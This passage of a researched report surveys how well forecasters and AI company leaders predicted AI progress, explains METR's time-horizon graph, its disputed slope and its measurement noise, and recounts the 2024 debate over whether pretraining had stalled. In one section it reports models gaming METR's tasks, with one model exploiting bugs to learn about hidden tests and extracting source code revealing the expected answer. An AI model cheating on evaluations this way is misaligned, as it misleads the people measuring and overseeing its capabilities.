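The comparison also included two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

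The formulas did well in the tournament partly because so many of the questions involved rare events or slow-moving quantities, which the recent past predicts well. The result applies less well to new benchmarks, such as MATH in 2021. Few models had attempted MATH, and their scores were too low and too few to establish a trend. A no-change forecast would have been off by more than 40 points within a year. Trend lines are most useful for measures with a longer history. For those measures, the tournament's result puts the burden of proof on forecasters who depart from the trend in either direction.

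The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. They compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks from AI and other threats by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. An expert who was right about MMLU therefore deserves some trust about next year's benchmarks, but the tournament gives no grounds for extending that trust to forecasts for 2100.

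A later survey supports the same conclusion. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, more than 400 people forecast AI benchmark scores, company revenues and public attitudes for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior, with 73% reporting some professional or academic experience in AI. As a group, they expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030. But the forecasts of those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as the forecasts of those who expected it later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

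This group's central forecasts for benchmarks were about right, unlike those of 2021 and 2022, although it underestimated revenue growth. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, all prominent believers in rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but each did worst on a test of software engineering or AI research where he had expected more progress than occurred. Two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored much higher than earlier ones. Seeing such a jump may stop forecasters from underestimating progress, at least for a year.

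### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute is now surveying a much broader group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the survey, which began in the summer of 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is meant to run until 2028, with a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month.

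The panel's first published forecast to go badly wrong concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. In a survey wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing.

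A reader of that report pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the question was written, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. On 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was almost certainly too low, but the model may not have made five years of progress. The question is also resolved by the best score on any version of a changing set of problems, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it.

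The panel's forecast of time horizons is more revealing because this measure already had a long trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given success rate. METR measures it mainly on software tasks. In late April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was more than four-fifths of the gain the median expert expected, with over seven months of the year left.

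The median expert was in effect forecasting that progress would immediately slow to about its pre-2024 rate. The forecast rise in the 80% horizon, from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, is growth by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a factor of about 3 a year for the period before 2024 and 10 a year for the period since. At the faster rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about 7.5 hours by the end of 2026.

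The experts' longer forecast was more cautious still. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Together with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies growth of only about 24% a year from then on. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a plateau. Many may also have answered each question separately without noticing that their answers implied a sudden slowdown. An outsider could have nearly matched the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 by extending the slower of the two trends, which gives about 3.2 hours.

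Superforecasters expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts, so neither group reliably predicts faster progress than the other.

### What the panel believes about the long run

The same wave, held in April and May 2026, also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). It was defined as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what human labour costs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If so, the experts' median year for this was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

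Company leaders have named much earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. Their definitions are looser than the panel's and include neither a limit on cost nor a vote by experts, so the difference in dates overstates the disagreement. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050.

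If leaders' early dates came from knowledge that circulates within the industry, the panel's industry members should have forecast faster progress than its economists. The institute compared the four types of expert and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. The test is weak for this purpose because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. Still, it suggests that the disagreement is between the heads of those companies and nearly everyone else, rather than between industry and academia.

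The panel's views have been moving closer to the leaders'. In 2025 and again in 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasts in larger surveys have shifted further. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task came forward by 13 years, to 2047. People who expect to revise their forecasts in one direction should do so immediately, so a long run of revisions the same way suggests that forecasters have been reacting too slowly, though we can't tell from it how much further they should revise.

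One of LEAP's most quoted results should be read with care. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030, and first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and then titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030.

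These questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would claim to see it even if it didn't. The expert should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Under the same assumptions, an expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Many respondents probably missed the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing, but there is no way to tell which respondents did so.

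The institute corrected its wording. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design because a vote can be scored in 2030, unlike an opinion about which scenario came true. He also said the error made little difference to the report's main findings, which seems fair for the other questions, since most of them concern measurable quantities. The correction doesn't address Bouchard's further complaint that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. An expert who expected less had no suitable option and may have taken the slow scenario as a baseline.

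The institute had a similar argument with Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, over a wave that asked when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary had made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about this when the full report was more guarded. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute had announced by July 2026 that AI agents were probably level with skilled humans on its test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points.

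LEAP has yet to rank its members by accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wave that closed on 10 June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, but the order didn't count because the models had already been released. In the next wave, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, members mostly forecast what would follow if progress were slow or rapid, so their answers give little indication of which to expect.

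### Scoring the leaders' dates

Company leaders can be wrong too, so their predictions need to be scored separately, even though some people take the poor record of broad panels on benchmarks as vindicating the leaders. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of these predictions. Some are now due or nearly due, and the table adds an earlier one by Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI.

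| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI "increasingly likely" to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Miss |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything in 2025, or in 2026 "for sure" | Almost certain miss |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2025 | AI probably better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen by 2026 | Almost certain miss |
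| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians likely within a year | Hit, or close to it |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Depends on the success rate required |

Musk's first deadline passed with AI well short of what he had predicted. Nearly four months later, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a person no more than about an hour and a half. His second prediction and Mostaque's still had a few weeks left to run in early December 2026, but Musk's fails if any human outperforms AI, and Mostaque's fails if humans still do any screen-based job better. Forecasting provides both counterexamples, since four of the ten professionals in Metaculus's summer tournament beat every individual AI system.

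Schmidt's prediction about mathematics was much more accurate. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad within months, and by the summer of 2026 they were solving important open problems. In 2022, the superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal at 2.3%. Schmidt also expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years, a period that runs into 2027.

Schrittwieser did not specify a success rate in his prediction, and whether he was right depends on which rate is used. At 80% success, the longest horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so he was wrong by a wide margin. He was probably right by METR's more lenient standard of 50% success, which gives horizons several times as long. An employer would hardly say that a worker who fails half of their assignments can work alone for a full day, but researchers routinely use the 50% figure.

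*Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a similarly mixed record. Aschenbrenner predicted an enormous rise in AI spending, and spending has grown even faster than he expected. He also predicted that freely downloadable models would fall further behind the leading models, but in mid-2026 the best downloadable models were only about three to six months behind.

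These examples can't establish anyone's success rate, because there are too few of them and they were obviously chosen for being striking. Most also lack probabilities, so they can't be scored as the XPT scored its participants. Words like "likely" and "probably" allow for some misses, whereas "for sure" allows for none. The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, so a single failure at 100% confidence results in an infinite penalty.

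Even so, the leaders' failed predictions concern all humans, all jobs or everything that people can do, whereas the better predictions name a subject or a length of task. A single exception makes a claim about everything false, and uneven progress in AI has left many exceptions. The panels' worst errors were on individual benchmarks that training could target directly. Those errors are a reason to expect the next benchmark to be beaten sooner than the median expert thinks, but they don't show how long the last exceptions will remain. It would therefore be a mistake to average a leader's date of 2027 with a panel's date of 2050.

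## METR's time-horizon graph and the dispute over its slope

The experts who forecast in spring 2026 that time horizons would grow about threefold a year expected growth to return to the slower rate seen in the earlier part of METR's graph. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the graph the most famous chart in AI and thinks it has done a lot to create the impression that progress is accelerating. Its critics dispute how steep the line is, how long the trend will last and what the vertical axis measures.

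### How METR measures a time horizon

No single benchmark suits both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the coding agents of 2025. METR compares such different models by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), combined 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest take up to 16 hours.

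METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very slow worker. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

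METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted chance is 80%, so it depends on β as well as *h*.

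A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chances vary from task to task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

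METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date. In the original study, the points lay close to a straight line, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

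### From seven months to three and a half

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times a year, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows a little over 10 times.

METR had suspected the faster rate early on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again from several starting years:

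| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row uses the old estimates for models before 2023. METR rounds the 196 days in that row up to seven months. The popular figure of 3.5 months lies between the last two rows. The last row is the least certain because it covers less than two years of releases.

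On both sets of tasks, a later starting year gives a shorter doubling time, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up, but they did make it look larger. When METR added them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The figure of 17 times growth a year therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as the starting date.

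### A jump, a steeper line or a rising curve

A shorter recent doubling time could come from a one-off jump, after which growth continues at its old rate. The growth rate could also have risen once and stayed at its new level, which would appear as a steeper straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Or the growth rate may still be rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how a one-hour horizon would grow in each case.

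| What happens | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change: doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| One-off jump: an immediate fourfold gain, then doubling every 7 months | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| Steeper line: doubling every 3.5 months | 11 hours | 116 hours |
| Continuing acceleration: a first doubling in 3.5 months, and each later one 10% quicker | 16 hours | about 2,000 hours |

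After one year, the jump, the steeper line and the continuing acceleration give similar horizons, and METR's measurements are too imprecise to tell them apart. After two years, the largest horizon is almost fifty times the smallest. Two people can therefore agree about what has happened so far and still expect very different results over the next year.

In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI tried to tell such patterns apart using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, the second was a pair of unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and the third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a curve that barely bends to a hyperbola, which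 reaches infinity on a definite date.

Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For METR's series, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions for later models were from the results. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. The main conclusions held whether it used only record-setting models, all the main releases, or either of two daily versions of the record.

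The pair of separate lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, where the single straight line did. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Some of the continuously steepening curves predicted nearly as well, however, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Leaving WeirdML aside, the test is strong evidence against an unchanged trend on the other three measures, but it provides little evidence about whether growth is still speeding up.

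The winning curve also had the benefit of hindsight. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the others in 2026, when everyone knew that they had done unusually well, and nobody could have fitted a line to them in January 2024. The reasoning label doesn't cleanly explain their results either, because over the same few months companies began using more computing power per answer and much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also warns that progress outside programming and mathematics may not have sped up as much.

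### A curve that flattens

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the boldest sceptical case. They argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a curve that levels off at least as well as one that keeps rising. Their simplest version is an S-shaped curve in time:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *d* is the model's release date and γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches but never passes. The curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens. Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

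The average squared error of their curve was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential. They acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because they had chosen their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in raw time also gives the newest models nearly all the weight, because missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts for far more than missing a two-second horizon by half.

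An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at that time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although the margin of error included the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, even the bottom of METR's range was above five hours.

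Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a base model's ability and its reasoning ability multiply each other:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Both *b* and *r* are S-curves, and *r* applies only to reasoning models. The idea is that a new technique improves quickly and then levels off, but overall progress can look exponential as long as another technique arrives in time to take over. The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

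Progress was faster than this forecast even before the flattening was due to begin. A horizon that started at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 (METR's revised figure) and doubled every seven months would have reached about four hours in April 2026. METR estimated 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, with a lower limit of 8.5 hours. The flattening hasn't appeared since then either. METR released an update with much longer tasks in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

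One reason METR gives on its page for not fitting S-curves is that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, as happened here. But Ge and colleagues had said that their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They had a point about fragility, because if data from 15 models cannot rule out a plateau, they cannot establish a permanent exponential or a continuing acceleration either. METR's line will keep rising only if new improvements replace those that run out, and the past trend doesn't guarantee that.

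### How precise the recent points are

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for the last models that it could place on its January 2026 suite, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
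| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the main reason people thought progress had sped up again in early 2026. Lee pointed out in April that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The later interval in the table is slightly narrower, but still covers about 15 months of progress at METR's usual rate of growth. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's time horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's, so the doubling that caused the excitement almost disappears.

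The intervals are wide because METR has too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops below 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of those 31. Five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

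Cheating made the next measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The interval for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly from the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but it can't be used as evidence for the trend because it already relies on it.

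The slope is known more precisely than any single point because every model faces the same tasks, so a badly chosen task tends to shift their horizons in the same direction. For models released since 2023, METR's current estimate of the doubling time is 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, which means growth of between 5 and 11 times a year. Even the low end is well above METR's original estimate of 3.3 times a year, so noise in the last few points can't explain the steeper slope.

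### Objections to the tasks

Much criticism of the graph concerns the height of the line, which matters less for acceleration than its slope. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. METR replies on its page that horizons at 50% and 80% have followed very similar trends, and that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Requiring more reliability lowers the line but doesn't necessarily make it less steep.

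Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer scores the answers, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR accepts much of this. It says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hired were new to the projects. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

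If METR's human completion times were all ten times too long, every time horizon would be ten times too long as well. Correcting the error would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, and at current rates models would make up the difference in about 14 months. The slope is wrong only if the error varies with task length. That could easily have happened, because METR mostly timed people on the shorter tasks and estimated the times for the longer ones.

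The slope may also differ for other kinds of work. In 2025, METR looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons varied widely and the data were weaker. But all of these areas had clear measures of success. Naam's figures from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons and slower growth on everyday research.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks, partly in response to this problem. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was unsurprised by the results. These show that models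 are better at checkable work than at judgement, but measuring how fast their judgement improves will require data from several generations of models.

### Whether the indices share a flaw

The ECI and METR's graph agree closely. Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. The ECI's recent rise of 14 points a year therefore implies that horizons grow about sevenfold a year, which is almost exactly METR's rate for models since 2023. The same flaw in measurement could have produced both bends, so the two sources may not be independent confirmation.

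Suppose that a long programming task consists of 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 36%. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with sets of much longer ones, so a steady improvement in the underlying skill could produce slow growth at first and faster growth once models reached the longer tasks. The new benchmarks that entered the ECI around 2024 may have had a similar effect, if small differences in ability made a large difference to scores on them. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark rather than a combination, shows no acceleration.

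*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives the suspicion some support. METR assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and these estimates predicted the results better. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

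The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, which probably explains part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's estimates then rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every four months. The easy stretch cannot explain that later growth, because without another cause growth should have slowed again once models got past half an hour. The join between short and long tasks might explain it, since its effect would last as long as models were working through the long tasks, but nobody has shown that the effect is big enough.

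### Whether the line has bent again

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later worked on risk at METR, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, according to Cotra's own account, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half the forecast figure, with ten months left. Cotra did not take the estimate literally but still concluded that the forecast had been too low.

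The public graph can't show whether this was a second speed-up. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, about four and a half months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 17.4 hours, doubling every 2.4 months. If the true figure for Mythos was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 5.5 months and growth had slowed. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was about five weeks. Epoch AI's test can't resolve the question because METR published the Mythos estimate three weeks after it.

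The data support a jump in 2024 followed by a steeper line, at least in programming and mathematics, though it is unclear how much of the bend came from the tests. The data do not show that growth on METR's scale has kept speeding up since. The better evidence for a further increase is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic since October 2025, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

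## Whether pretraining had stalled: the dispute of 2024 and OpenAI's figures of 2026

METR's graph measures finished models, so it can't show which stage of training improved them. In late 2024 the argument about the pace of AI turned to one stage, pretraining, and whether more of it would still improve models. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies had figures that could settle the question until OpenAI published its own in November 2026.

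### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers then train the resulting base model further, largely by reinforcement learning, until it can answer questions and work through problems.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for all *N* tokens in the test text and averaging the results gives the loss:

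$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the negative logarithms would be about 0.11 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.86. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, here 2.36, so the model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.36 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

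Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model whose loss per token is 0.15 lower than another's gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million times higher (*e* to the power 15), but we can't infer from this how much better it will be at fixing a bug.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text from the words before it. Scaling laws usually have the form

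$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the computing used in training, *E* is the unavoidable part of the loss, and *A* and α are constants. If computing grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. A chart of loss against time should therefore flatten gradually even when pretraining is working exactly as expected.

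Companies usually treat these figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders could not easily measure the loss themselves, because the companies mostly sell models that have been through further training, which changes the probabilities the models assign to words.

### The dispute of 2024

In March 2022 Marcus argued in the magazine Nautilus that deep learning was hitting a wall. He pointed out that scaling laws were only observed regularities, which might stop holding, and that predicting the next word well was not the same as understanding. He expected systems built on deep learning alone to stay unreliable, and recommended combining deep learning with the symbols and explicit rules of older AI. When he reviewed the article two years later, he stood by it because language models still made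 things up and reasoned unreliably.

The article's complaint about reliability has held up better than its claim that progress was hitting a wall. METR's time horizons at 80% success are still several times shorter than those at 50%. But GPT-4, released only a year after the article, was a large improvement on its predecessors.

By late 2024, people inside the companies had doubts too. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports published that November. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, the sources were employees of the three companies, all of which were shifting attention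 from pretraining to fine-tuning and to models that take several steps before answering.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the most influential believers in scale, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus took the reports to confirm what he had been arguing since 2022.

Company leaders denied that anything was wrong. Sam Altman wrote that "there is no wall", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the scaling of pretraining was intact. The research firm SemiAnalysis was more specific. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well, but that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade its output. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its previous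 Opus model and $15 for the new Sonnet. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to one much cheaper to run, it has little reason to sell the large one.

In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned against relying on industry insiders, whether they claimed that scaling would continue or that it had stalled. They thought people had believed in continued scaling for so long mainly because industry leaders kept promising it, and that these leaders had a poor record of prediction. They were just as wary of Sutskever's change of mind. At OpenAI he had reason to promote scaling because the company needed to raise money. By late 2024 he was running a startup with much less capital than its rivals, and had to persuade investors that it could compete anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that letting models compute for longer before answering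 could bring rapid gains in the short term, especially on problems with clear right answers. OpenAI announced o3 the same month.

Some of the disagreement was about what "pretraining has stalled" meant. It could mean that larger training runs no longer reduced the loss, that companies had stopped doing much larger runs, or that the reductions in loss were no longer worth their cost. A disappointing Orion was compatible with any of these, but only the first would have meant that the scaling laws had failed.

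### What OpenAI's record shows about 2023 to 2025

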